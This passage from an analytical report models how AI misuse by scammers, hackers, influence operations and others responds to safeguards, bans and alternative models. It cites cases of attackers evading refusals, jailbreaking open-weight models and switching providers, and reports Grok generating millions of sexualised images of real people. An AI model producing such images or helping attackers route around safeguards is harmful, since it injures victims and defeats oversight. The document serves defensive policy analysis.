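AI access makes up only 2% of the scam crew's costs and 3% of the extortion crew's. Yet a tenfold rise in its price would cut their profits by 54% and 32%. The reason is that an extra cost comes entirely out of profit, which is much smaller than the total budget. If A is what a crew spends on AI and the price rises m-fold, then

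new profit = old profit − (m − 1) · A

so an analyst should compare AI spending with profit rather than with total costs. The scam crew would break even if AI became about 18 times as expensive, and the extortion crew at 29 times.

These are worst cases for the crews, because the formula assumes they keep buying the same thing. The scam crew wouldn't pay $600 for an underground account if it could open an official one for $200. Five official accounts would cost it $1,000 a month, leaving a profit of $4,300, only 14% less than before. The official price therefore limits how much a higher underground price can reduce the crew's profit, unless bans and identity checks keep the crew from opening official accounts.

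For the extortion crew, a tenfold rise is the same as losing its 90% discount. Protecting customers' keys so well that the crew had to pay the official price would cost it $22,500 a month, more than a doubling of its wage bill would. But if the crew stole its own keys and had no easy way to sell them, its AI costs would start near zero and stay there even after a tenfold rise.

The extortion crew also has to cover its expenses until a victim pays. Income that averages $150,000 a month might arrive as a single payment of $900,000 every six months. The crew spends $37,500 a month on AI, tools, wages and access to victims' systems, so it needs $225,000 to last six months without income. If AI cost ten times as much, it would need $360,000. A well-funded gang could afford that, but a new crew might run out of money before its first victim pays.

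The results depend most on the takings, which are also the least certain figure. If the scam crew took in $17,000 a month instead of $20,000, its profit would be $2,900, and a tenfold rise in the price of AI would cut that profit by 93%. If it took in $23,000, the same rise would cut its profit by 38%. Evidence of what such crews earn would therefore improve the estimate more than the exact price of a stolen account.

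## Estimate what attackers would use instead

In the example budgets, each crew kept using AI as its price rose, and the scam crew's only alternative was to open official accounts. A real crew could also go back to templates, hire more people to write messages, or download a model and run it. A safeguard prevents less harm if those options work well.

### Compare the same attacker with and without the AI system

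Marginal uplift is the extra harm an attacker can do with an AI system compared with the best alternative available without it:

uplift = harm with the AI system − harm with the best alternative

Both terms have to describe the same person over the same period, with the same skills, money and contacts. If a novice with a chatbot could have downloaded a free script instead, comparing him with a novice who has nothing exaggerates the uplift. Comparing him with an expert who works without AI understates it.

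"Best" means best for the attacker, which may not be the most harmful option. Suppose a crew earns $5,000 a month with AI and costs its victims $20,000. Without AI, it could earn $3,000 from a template scam that costs victims $15,000, or $2,000 from extortion that costs them $60,000. A profit-seeking crew would pick the template scam, so the uplift is $5,000. But if its members could earn $3,500 in ordinary jobs, they would give up crime without AI, and the uplift would be the full $20,000.

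The list of alternatives also depends on who is deciding. A company should count its rivals' models, but a regulator shouldn't if its rule would cover them all.

### The share of harm that a block removes

Suppose a safeguard blocks a group of attackers. A share σ of them switch to something else and then do r times their former harm, while the rest stop. The harm that remains is σ·r of the original, so the share removed is

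1 − σ·r

If 70% of blocked attackers switch to another tool and keep 90% of their effectiveness, the block removes 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37% of the group's harm. If they keep only 30%, it removes 79%. So an AI company that sees most of its banned users turn up elsewhere may have prevented a little harm or a lot.

The formula works only if σ is the share of harm done by attackers who switch, rather than the share of attackers who switch, because large operations have more money and more reason to switch. Suppose ten out of 100 attackers do 90% of the harm. All ten switch, as do 27 of the other 90, and everyone who switches remains 90% as effective. Counting every attacker equally gives σ = 0.37 and a 67% reduction in harm. Weighting attackers by the harm they do gives σ = 0.93 and a 16% reduction.

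The result also applies only to attackers the safeguard blocks. If they account for half of all the harm done with the model, cutting their harm by 37% cuts the total by about 18%. And r can be greater than 1, for instance if a banned fraudster joins a bigger gang.

### Scripts, kits and templates

Attackers doing routine work would lose little by switching from AI to older tools. Forum users already preferred ready-made scripts for malware, and Verizon found that AI-assisted malware mostly used techniques with dozens of known examples. In October 2025, OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking malware developer and found no evidence that ChatGPT had given him any capability he couldn't have got from several public sources.

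That leaves out time, though. In another case from the same report, AI helped a group of Chinese-speaking hackers make fewer language errors, write routine code faster and fix failures more quickly. Suppose routine programming takes up half the time of an attack without AI, and AI halves that programming time. Each attack then takes a third longer without AI than with it, so an attacker who works the same hours without AI completes three-quarters as many, and r is 0.75.

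In phishing, r depends on what the attacker used AI for. Going by Czybik and colleagues' university trial, a crew that used AI to write generic emails would lose nothing by returning to a template. If the crew had used AI to personalise its emails, its click rate would drop from 10.0% to 3.9%, which makes r about 0.39.

### Cheap and forced labour

People can write more effective emails than AI and still be a poor substitute for it, because they are slower. In the same trial, 24.2% of recipients clicked on emails that people had personalised. But if each email takes ten minutes to write, a crew that can pay for 100 hours of work sends only 600 and gets about 145 clicks. With AI, it could send 10,000 and get 1,000 clicks. Measured by clicks, r is about 0.15.

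Workers can more easily replace AI in scams where each victim already gets a lot of attention. The Cambodian scam "Date Bait" could have replaced its chatbot receptionist with a worker, though losing AI translation between its supervisors and workers might have hurt it more. Losing AI would have hurt the Chinese dating-app studio far more, because replacing its AI personas would have taken about 490 full-time workers. At the $800 monthly wage assumed for the invented scam crew, they would have cost $392,000 a month.

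A scam compound that uses forced labour can pay less than that, but it has to house and guard its workers. The switch also makes the operation harder to keep secret, because it adds workers who might escape or talk to the police.

Governments can afford far more labour than most criminals can. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose reports described 300 people working on influence operations in a single province. An organisation like that can continue its operations without any particular chatbot.

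### Another hosted model

Many attackers already have a second model. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly catching people who seemed to use several models, and repeated in February 2026 that attackers may use different models at different points in one workflow. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), they typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models.

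An attacker who uses two models can't necessarily replace one with the other. A Russian influence operation called "Stop News" had ChatGPT write video scripts and prompts, apparently for another company's video generator. The two models did different jobs, so losing either would have interrupted the work. But an attacker who already has accounts with several AI companies can probably replace a lost model faster.

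The clearest documented switch involves the Chinese law enforcement user. In mid-October 2025 he asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month he asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. His reports also mentioned experiments with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on local computers, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

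The campaign reached almost nobody. OpenAI found YouTube videos with at most four views and a meme with 108, and the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The low reach could mean that r was close to zero, but ChatGPT's help might also have made no difference, in which case r was close to 1 and there was little harm to prevent. The campaign broadly followed the plan the user had written himself, and his unit's other work did badly too. Of more than 50,000 posts on foreign platforms, fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments.

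Attackers can switch to another hosted model by buying a new account, which costs tens of dollars on the underground market, but this exposes the operation to a second company's investigators. OpenAI linked an influence operation it had disrupted to another on Claude because Anthropic had published details. Attackers can also return to the company that banned them. Stop News did this, but with far fewer AI-generated images than before. The French agency VIGINUM noticed the same drop after Meta and OpenAI published reports on the operation.

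### Open-weight models

Attackers who switch to an open-weight model usually get a less capable one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into an index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of this kind for hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists estimates for general ability.

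| Date of estimate | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | Average of the best | 3 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | Average of the best | 4 | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | AISI |
| July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Barry |
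| December 2026 | New long simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5, counting from the release of its weights | AISI |

A model that is six months behind may write a scam message just as well and still fail to break into a company, so a gap in months is not an estimate of r. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, according to SecurityBuzz. A skilled hacker could take over where GLM-5.2 stalled, so r might be fairly high for him, but a novice who can't finish the job alone gets little or nothing from the first 11 steps.

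These tests are easier than real attacks because nobody is defending the simulated network. AISI also has fewer long simulations than short tasks and treats the simulations as weaker evidence.

The attacker may save money by switching. A full-length run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. But these are advertised prices for using the models on the developers' servers, where someone else may be able to read the requests. To keep requests secret, an attacker would have to run the model on their own hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year, so an attacker using a home computer may have to accept a model that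 is further behind the leading ones.

Hughes and colleagues found that jailbreaks for the main hosted models became hard to find after late 2024 and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some forum users switched to open-weight models on their own machines, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but they found these models worse, slower and demanding on hardware. Hughes and colleagues took this as compelling evidence that safeguards make it harder for beginners to use AI on a large scale.

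That evidence comes from before 2026, and the alternatives have improved a great deal since. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques never worked against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but others agree about the model's abilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the earlier GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, and later rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

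Models without safety restrictions are easy to find. SecurityBuzz reports that ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and more than 22 million downloads of them in 30 days. The download count doesn't measure how many attackers use these models, because one person can download a model many times and many people want them for legal purposes.

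### How to estimate σ and r

A company can start by tracking the attackers it bans through returning accounts, reports from other companies, and traces outside its platform, such as scam websites or reused malware. It also needs a comparison group, because some attackers would have stopped without a ban. This group could be attackers the company detected but didn't ban until a few months later, if the delay had nothing to do with the attackers themselves.

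Suppose three months after a ban, 60 out of 100 banned operations are still active, compared with 85 out of 100 similar operations that the company hasn't banned yet. Then σ is 60/85, or about 0.71. If the active banned operations send 4,000 messages a week each and the active unbanned ones send 5,000, r is 0.8. The ban has removed about 44% of the messages.

The analyst could have got the same answer from the totals, since 60 × 4,000 messages is 56% of 85 × 5,000. Measuring σ·r directly is often easier because it doesn't require knowing who switched, but separate estimates still help the company choose a response. If σ is low, the company might benefit more from detecting additional attackers. If σ and r are both high, it should probably work with the companies that attackers move to. Either estimate will be too optimistic if some attackers switch without leaving traces.

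The release of a new open-weight model provides another test, because it improves the alternatives while hosted models' safeguards stay the same. If poor alternatives had been limiting blocked attackers, those attackers' output should rise after the release. It should rise more for long break-ins than for scam messages, for which older models were already good enough. But good models now come out so often that an analyst may have only a few weeks of data before the next one.

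Prices can show what a model is worth to the people who buy it. If a criminal pays $60 a month for stolen access to a leading model when an open-weight one would cost him $20, he must expect the leading model to be worth at least $40 a month more, though the price doesn't show how much more. Underground prices doubled in 2026, which suggests that many buyers don't consider open-weight models equally good, but many of those buyers aren't attackers.

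### Do blocked offenders simply move elsewhere?

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, because people raise the same objection to locks, street lighting and police patrols. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. Those evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved to another place, time, target, method or offence. Crime had moved in 26% of the observations, and in 27% it also fell where nobody had intervened. When crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there was usually smaller than the original reduction.

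Evaluators saw some displacement in 26% of the places they looked, which is not the share of offenders who moved. Comparing the increase nearby with the original reduction gives better evidence for σ·r, and suggests that it was usually below 1.

A later review, *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), combined the results of 16 studies of police work in high-crime areas and reached a similar conclusion. Crime fell in the areas where the police concentrated. The estimated change in surrounding areas was also a decrease, but it wasn't statistically significant.

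Applying these crime studies to AI may make safeguards look more effective than they are. Someone banned from one chatbot can open another in a minute, while a burglar who moves to another district has to travel there and learn its streets. Evaluators also look for displaced crime mostly in nearby places, so they could miss a burglar who took up online fraud.

Booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for a few tens of dollars a month, are a closer comparison. Their customers, too, can switch to a competitor in minutes. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack records to measure how attacks changed after police action. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. When HackForums, a popular hacking forum, closed its booter market in 2016, attacks fell for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with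 website seizures, cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp and colleagues, 2019) studied the same operation using traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction.

The most detailed study, *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), covers a larger operation that began in December 2022. It found that more than half of the seized websites came back, typically within a day, but with 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% for six weeks at most. After a second wave of seizures in 2023, every booter returned, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

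Measuring only the seized websites would have greatly overstated the operation's success. If about half returned with at most 20% of their visitors, the police removed roughly 90% of those sites' business. But total attacks recovered within weeks, presumably because customers went to other booters. A 30% fall lasting six weeks amounts to only about 3.5% of a year's attacks.

The claim that blocked offenders simply move elsewhere was wrong in the first weeks but mostly right within a few months. AI companies have an advantage over the police because they can ban accounts every day instead of acting once every few years, but a ban carries no threat of arrest.

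### "They could do it anyway"

People sometimes argue that a safeguard is pointless because attackers could do the same thing without the model. This is right only if an alternative exists, the attacker in question can use it, it is as good as the model, and it stays unregulated. Someone who is 80% sure of each condition, and thinks the conditions are independent, should be only 41% sure of the conclusion.

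For generic text and code, such as a passable scam message or a simple program, attackers can use templates, free scripts or any of dozens of models instead. For the most advanced abilities, they may have no alternative for a while. No open-weight model could match Mythos Preview when it appeared in April 2026.

An alternative may exist that a particular attacker can't use. Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware or a rented server, and someone who can set it up. A scam compound with hundreds of workers can have them do a chatbot's work, but a lone scammer can't. Crime-as-a-service narrows these differences, but the attacker then has to pay and trust a supplier.

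For short, common tasks, the alternative is about as good, so r is close to 1 and blocking one model achieves little. Blocking achieves more against long operations that an AI agent runs by itself, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If one model completes each of 32 steps 99% of the time and another does so 95% of the time, the first finishes the whole attack in 72% of attempts and the second in 19%. That makes r about 0.27 for attackers who can't help the model when it fails.

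Open-weight models are becoming better substitutes for closed ones, even for long operations. By December 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three of AISI's new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest one. Attackers of well-defended targets may still gain a lot from the newest closed models, but they can now do much more without them than they could in the spring.

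Assuming that alternatives will stay unregulated is partly a choice. Suppose two companies offer equally useful models, and an attacker can do 100 units of harm with either model or 40 with his best option outside the two. If only one company blocks him, he moves to the other and still does 100, so each company can truthfully say that its safeguard alone would change nothing. If both block him, the harm falls by 60%.

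Open-weight models are harder to include in such an arrangement. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but apparently doesn't cover open ones so far. Nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. Governments could still set rules for future releases, or for companies that rent out the hardware the largest models need.

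An ability that becomes freely available later can still be worth blocking now. Suppose open-weight models catch up after five months, so that r rises from 0.3 to 0.9 while σ stays at 0.7. The safeguard prevents 79% of the blocked attackers' harm for the first five months and 37% after that, or about 55% over the first year.

Defenders can also use the delay. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. But a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users.

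## Check for motives other than profit

An attacker's alternatives depend on what he wants. A scammer who loses his chatbot can take up extortion, because either crime can make him money. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner can't switch to a different victim. The profit calculation therefore describes the scammer fairly well but will mislead an analyst about the harasser, even if its prices are accurate.

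### Four questions about an attacker

An analyst can check for other motives by asking four questions about each case:

1. What does the attacker value? His choice of targets is evidence, and so is what he does when he has a chance to make money.
2. Who pays the costs? An employee whose boss buys the subscription has little reason to care about its price.
3. Who judges success? A scammer can count his money, but an employee has to satisfy a superior, and a vandal may want an audience.
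4. Does his behaviour change when costs do? The other answers tell the analyst what change to expect, and this one shows whether it happened.

Motive affects how an attacker responds to costs. Suppose three attackers each attack 50 targets a month until a safeguard makes every attack more expensive. The table shows how many targets each one attacks per month afterwards.

| Attacker | Costs rise by 20% | Costs double |
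|---|---|---|
| Fraudster who takes $100 per target and spends $60 | 50, at a smaller profit | None, since he would lose $20 on each |
| Political hacker with 100 free hours, who spends two on each target | 41 | 25 |
| Government contractor with a quota of 50 | 50, at a higher cost to the client | 50, at twice the cost to the client |

A small increase in costs hinders the political hacker more than the fraudster, but a large increase stops only the fraudster. Real attackers don't fit these patterns so neatly. For example, the hacker might give up his weekends to keep going, and the contractor's client might lose patience. But the patterns differ enough for an analyst to look for them in data.

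### A political hacker

GTG-50029, a lone French speaker, used stolen AI keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. He took donor and member records, and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. According to Anthropic, he then built a search service on the dark web where visitors could search by name for people linked to one political movement. The service held tens of millions of rows of data, partly from older breaches.

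Some of this data was worth money. ShinyHunters affiliates stole similar records and demanded payment for them, but Anthropic describes no ransom demand or sale by GTG-50029. That is good evidence of a political motive, although someone could have been paying him, or he might have planned to sell the data later.

He still seems to have economised on his own time. That was mostly what he put in, since the owners of the stolen keys paid for the AI, and he handed much of the work to AI agents. He resembles the hacker in the table, whose output depends on his free hours. If his output is limited in the same way, a safeguard that takes up more of his time should reduce the number of his victims, even though he has no profit to lose. This prediction is untested because nobody has published what he did after losing access.

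### "Dark Clark" and the boss

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a covert Russian campaign in Latin America called "Dark Clark" by the company. The campaign's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material. The reports took credit for events the operators had nothing to do with.

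An employee has interests of his own and knows more about his work than his boss does, which creates what economists call an agency problem. Suppose the boss rewards staff for each news story they claim to have planted. If planting a story takes 20 hours and claiming credit for someone else's takes one, an employee who cares only about the reward will claim other people's stories. He is behaving rationally, but his work does nothing for his employer's campaign.

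The Dark Clark operators weren't only trying to impress their superior, which they could probably have done with less effort. They impersonated education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the campaign 5 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, the highest rating it has given to one it disrupted.

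ChatGPT's records also cover only the work people did with ChatGPT. The operators controlled a research centre whose employees in Latin America apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees seem to have produced much of the centre's published material themselves. Reports could therefore make up most of the operators' ChatGPT use but only a small part of the campaign's work.

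Writing reports is also normal office work. The Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed at the same time used ChatGPT for internal reports too, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that used it to polish work reports. So the false claims of credit are better evidence of self-interest than the number of reports.

An earlier Russian case is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website listed many experts and published its own index of national sovereignty. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies. The social media posts promoting it got few views, yet one operator repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of activity on related Telegram channels. OpenAI suggests that the campaign was building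 assets it could expand later. The staff may also have been trying to impress a superior in Moscow. Only the superior's instructions or payments could show which explanation is right.

Managers can also use AI to counter the same problem. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator had Claude write employment contracts that required political loyalty, draw up rules for scoring staff articles, and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. Anthropic linked him to Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence network. AI therefore makes it easier for employees to exaggerate and for managers to check on them, so its net effect could be to help or harm such an organisation.

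Politology also seems to have paid for its staff's AI. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that investigators found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions connected to its work in that country. A higher price would affect the employees using these tools only if Politology cut their budgets.

### Sexual images and the Grok episode

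Most people who make sexual images of someone without consent have no obvious way to profit from them. They may want sexual gratification or to humiliate the person. The main obstacles for them are the time and skill required and the risk of getting caught.

Users of the social network X could ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter a photo, and Grok would post the result publicly from its own account. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok made about 312,000 images in the nine days before that and over 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. The newspaper conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the later images contained sexualised imagery of women, which is about 140 a minute.

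The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that about 23,000 of these showed children. It adds that the group didn't look at users' requests, so its estimate includes images of invented people as well as altered photos of real ones.

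The 14-fold rise came after the platform's owner had shown a huge audience what Grok could do and had apparently approved of it. A price close to zero doesn't by itself explain the rise, because Grok was already making images cheaply in the earlier nine days. The case fits Wortley's argument that situations can prompt and permit an offence that a person hadn't planned.

The images still had to be easy to make. If each one had taken an hour of skilled editing, 1.8 million of them would have required about 900 people working full-time for a year. Hughes and colleagues similarly distinguish tools that need specialist adaptation from tools that cause harm "out of the box". Almost nobody needed any skill to misuse Grok, so people could act on a passing impulse.

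Some requests suggest that the motive was humiliation. Futurism describes a trend of putting women in swastika bikinis, and one of the women targeted was a Holocaust survivor. But Grok replied in public by default, so we can infer little about what users wanted from the fact that the other images were public.

X limited image editing to paying users around 9 January and restricted the undressing of real people five days later. According to Futurism, Grok's website still produced sexual images for free in the meantime. Those few days could provide a test of users' motives. Users who wanted private gratification should have moved to the free website, while those who wanted an audience should have paid to keep editing on X. A fall in images on X wouldn't by itself show that the price mattered, because some users may have left to avoid giving the company a name and a card number.

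### Novices who want company

Hughes and colleagues argue that newcomers to criminal forums also want company and an identity as hackers. Underground hackers have traditionally admired technical mastery, so a program that a chatbot wrote may earn its owner less respect than one he struggled for a month to write himself.

A novice like that could reject a cheaper tool and still be pursuing his goals sensibly. He might also stay for years without earning anything. Someone who wanted only money should leave in that time, unless he kept expecting to get rich next month. A researcher could tell the two apart by seeing who stays after finding a well-paid legal job.

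### People who planned violence

Court and police records describe a few people who used chatbots before attempting violence. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he had come to kill the Queen. The court heard that he had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion chatbot, and that its replies had encouraged his plans. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, beginning in a psychiatric hospital.

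In January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself and blew up a car outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him already public information, along with warnings. That May, Guy Edward Bartkus died bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. According to a federal complaint, he had researched explosives with an AI chat app, and an acquaintance had sent him chemicals.

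None of these men wanted money, and two of them died in their own attacks. Punishment after the attack (the L in the profit calculation) can't deter someone who expects to die in it. Safeguards can still make the preparation harder or alert somebody in time.

The chatbots also seem to have played different roles. Replika encouraged Chail, which affected his wish to attack rather than the difficulty of attacking. Livelsberger and Bartkus wanted information. If public websites offered the same answers, the chatbots added little apart from any time they saved. These records can't show how often chatbots contribute to violence, since police rarely learn about people who got a refusal and gave up.

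### Biological research with unclear aims

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service used Claude for research on viruses or toxins. The research could lead to medical treatments but could also support weapons development. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it takes the cases as evidence that such research is going on, not that an attack is imminent.

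As far as we can tell, these scientists wanted grants, results and help with writing. One customer of a reseller got a complete grant application from Claude in about an hour. In another case, Anthropic's classifiers kept a researcher on its weakest models for weeks, and the company judged the help he got to be limited and mostly clerical. The classifiers blocked little in the two cases involving toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons rather than experts from studying new molecules.

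A scientist's motive may not reveal the programme's purpose. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed their work was basic or defensive. This reverses the usual agency problem, because the employer hid its aims from the staff. An analyst should ask what both the user and the funder value, although an AI company usually can't see the funder.

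The cases also don't show how common dangerous research is. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Mistakes and divided interests

Some behaviour looks irrational whatever the motive. The economist Herbert Simon used the term bounded rationality for how people decide with limited information, time and attention. They often settle for an option that seems good enough. Habit saves effort, which is one explanation for why the work-averse attackers kept using old exploits. Overconfidence leads people to expect too much from a plan or worry too little about getting caught.

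Agency problems can produce equally poor results even if everyone involved calculates well. The table sorts some of the errors seen in misuse records.

| Observed behaviour | Likely explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Customers paid for WormGPT and never received it | Limited information | A reasonable gamble at that price |
| Forum members finished programs with AI, then couldn't make money from them | Overconfidence | They enjoyed programming |
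| A ShinyHunters affiliate exposed his own server's address | Overconfidence or haste | Arrest seemed too unlikely to justify more care |
| Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for other people's work | Agency problem | They misjudged their own influence |
| A Chinese influence unit published over 50,000 posts that almost nobody shared | Agency problem, if the unit rewarded volume | A few successes were worth the effort |

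Feedback can help separate the explanations. A customer who didn't know a seller was a fraud should stop buying once he finds out. An employee who inflates his results already knows the truth, so he'll stop only when his boss starts checking. If neither changes his behavior, habit becomes a more likely explanation, or the analyst has misunderstood what the person wants.

### The defence that every motive counts

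A defender of the rational-attacker model can reply that none of these cases contradicts it, since Becker's "utility" was never limited to money. We can write this as

U = M + w·G

where M is money after all costs, G is how far the attacker achieves his other goal, and w is what a unit of that goal is worth to him in money.

This makes the theory too easy to defend. Suppose a political hacker spends 200 hours on a party's database and could have earned $20 an hour elsewhere. Under the model, exposing the party must have been worth at least $4,000 to him. If he had quit after ten hours, we would infer that it wasn't worth the remaining effort. Because w can take any value, the model fits both outcomes but wouldn't have predicted either one.

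The model becomes testable again if the analyst measures w from one decision and uses it to predict another. Suppose someone offers the hacker $10,000 to keep the database off the internet, and he refuses. Publishing it must be worth more than that to him, so he should also refuse $5,000 on the same terms a week later. If he accepts, his values or circumstances have changed, or the model is wrong. To conclude that they changed, the analyst would need evidence other than his acceptance.

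Real cases seldom include such convenient offers, but analysts can use other evidence. A hacker's earlier writings may reveal which opponents he hates most, and an organisation's pay rules show what its staff gain from a good report. With that evidence, a broad utility function can support the claim that attackers respond to incentives, but not the claim that they maximise profit. An analyst who first assumes that attackers want only money, then adds spite after a prediction fails, is using a different model.

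### What common misuse can't tell us about catastrophes

Most recorded AI misuse is fraud, hacking or propaganda. These cases provide little evidence about how likely someone is to kill thousands of people with AI's help. Scammers need victims who can pay, so they have almost nothing to gain from a pandemic. The people who might want to cause one are a different and far smaller group, and we can't estimate its size from fraud reports, however many we collect.

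Counting past catastrophes doesn't help much either. No known attack on that scale has involved an AI model in the four years since ChatGPT's release. The chance of four years without one would be 96% if the annual risk were 1%, and 99.96% if it were 0.01%, so the record barely helps us tell which estimate is right.

That uncertainty matters because a single event could outweigh all other losses. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $100 billion a year, nearly five times all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. At a 0.01% chance, it would be $1 billion a year, about a twentieth of the reported losses. Fraud data can't show which probability is closer to the truth, and how much to spend on prevention is a separate question.

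Ordinary misuse can still show whether banned users come back and whether classifiers hold up against persistent people. Anthropic banned one platform serving virologists, and the platform's operator was back within days. Someone planning a catastrophe might return just as easily.

The history of terrorism is a reason to expect fewer attempts than AI models' capabilities might suggest. Bombs and guns account for most attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, and the hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people with knives and passenger planes. Familiar weapons are cheap, and a group can be fairly sure they will work, while an exotic weapon may take years of effort and then fail. The people who used chatbots while planning violence also chose a crossbow and explosives. The prediction that attackers choose the cheapest adequate tool therefore seems to hold even for people who don't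 care about profit.

Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists, is the best-known exception. It tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s, with no known deaths, and then killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its attacks did less damage than many ordinary bombings, but the cult wanted to do much more and was held back partly by a lack of skill. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who already had the skill and the materials.

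The disagreement is largely about why terrorists have mostly used simple weapons. If they chose simple weapons because those served their aims, better AI will change little. If some wanted more destructive weapons but lacked the expertise to make them, AI might help them. Aum's failures show that at least one such group has existed. But advice from a model might not have been enough, because the cult struggled with practical laboratory work as well as knowledge. Records of failed and abandoned plots would be more useful than counts of completed attacks, since they can show what people wanted to do and where they got stuck.

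## Set the level and kind of safeguard spending

Records of past misuse leave the risk of a catastrophe very uncertain, but AI companies still have to set a budget every year. The economic rule is to keep spending on a safeguard until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of harm. For one safeguard and one kind of misuse, an analyst can estimate

net benefit = H·b·(1 − σ·r) − C − E

H is the yearly harm attackers do by this route, and b is the share of attempts the safeguard blocks. C is the safeguard's cost to the company, and E is the loss to legitimate users, for example when a model wrongly refuses to help them. The factor 1 − σ·r, from the estimate of attackers' alternatives, is the share of blocked harm that attackers don't go on to do with other tools.

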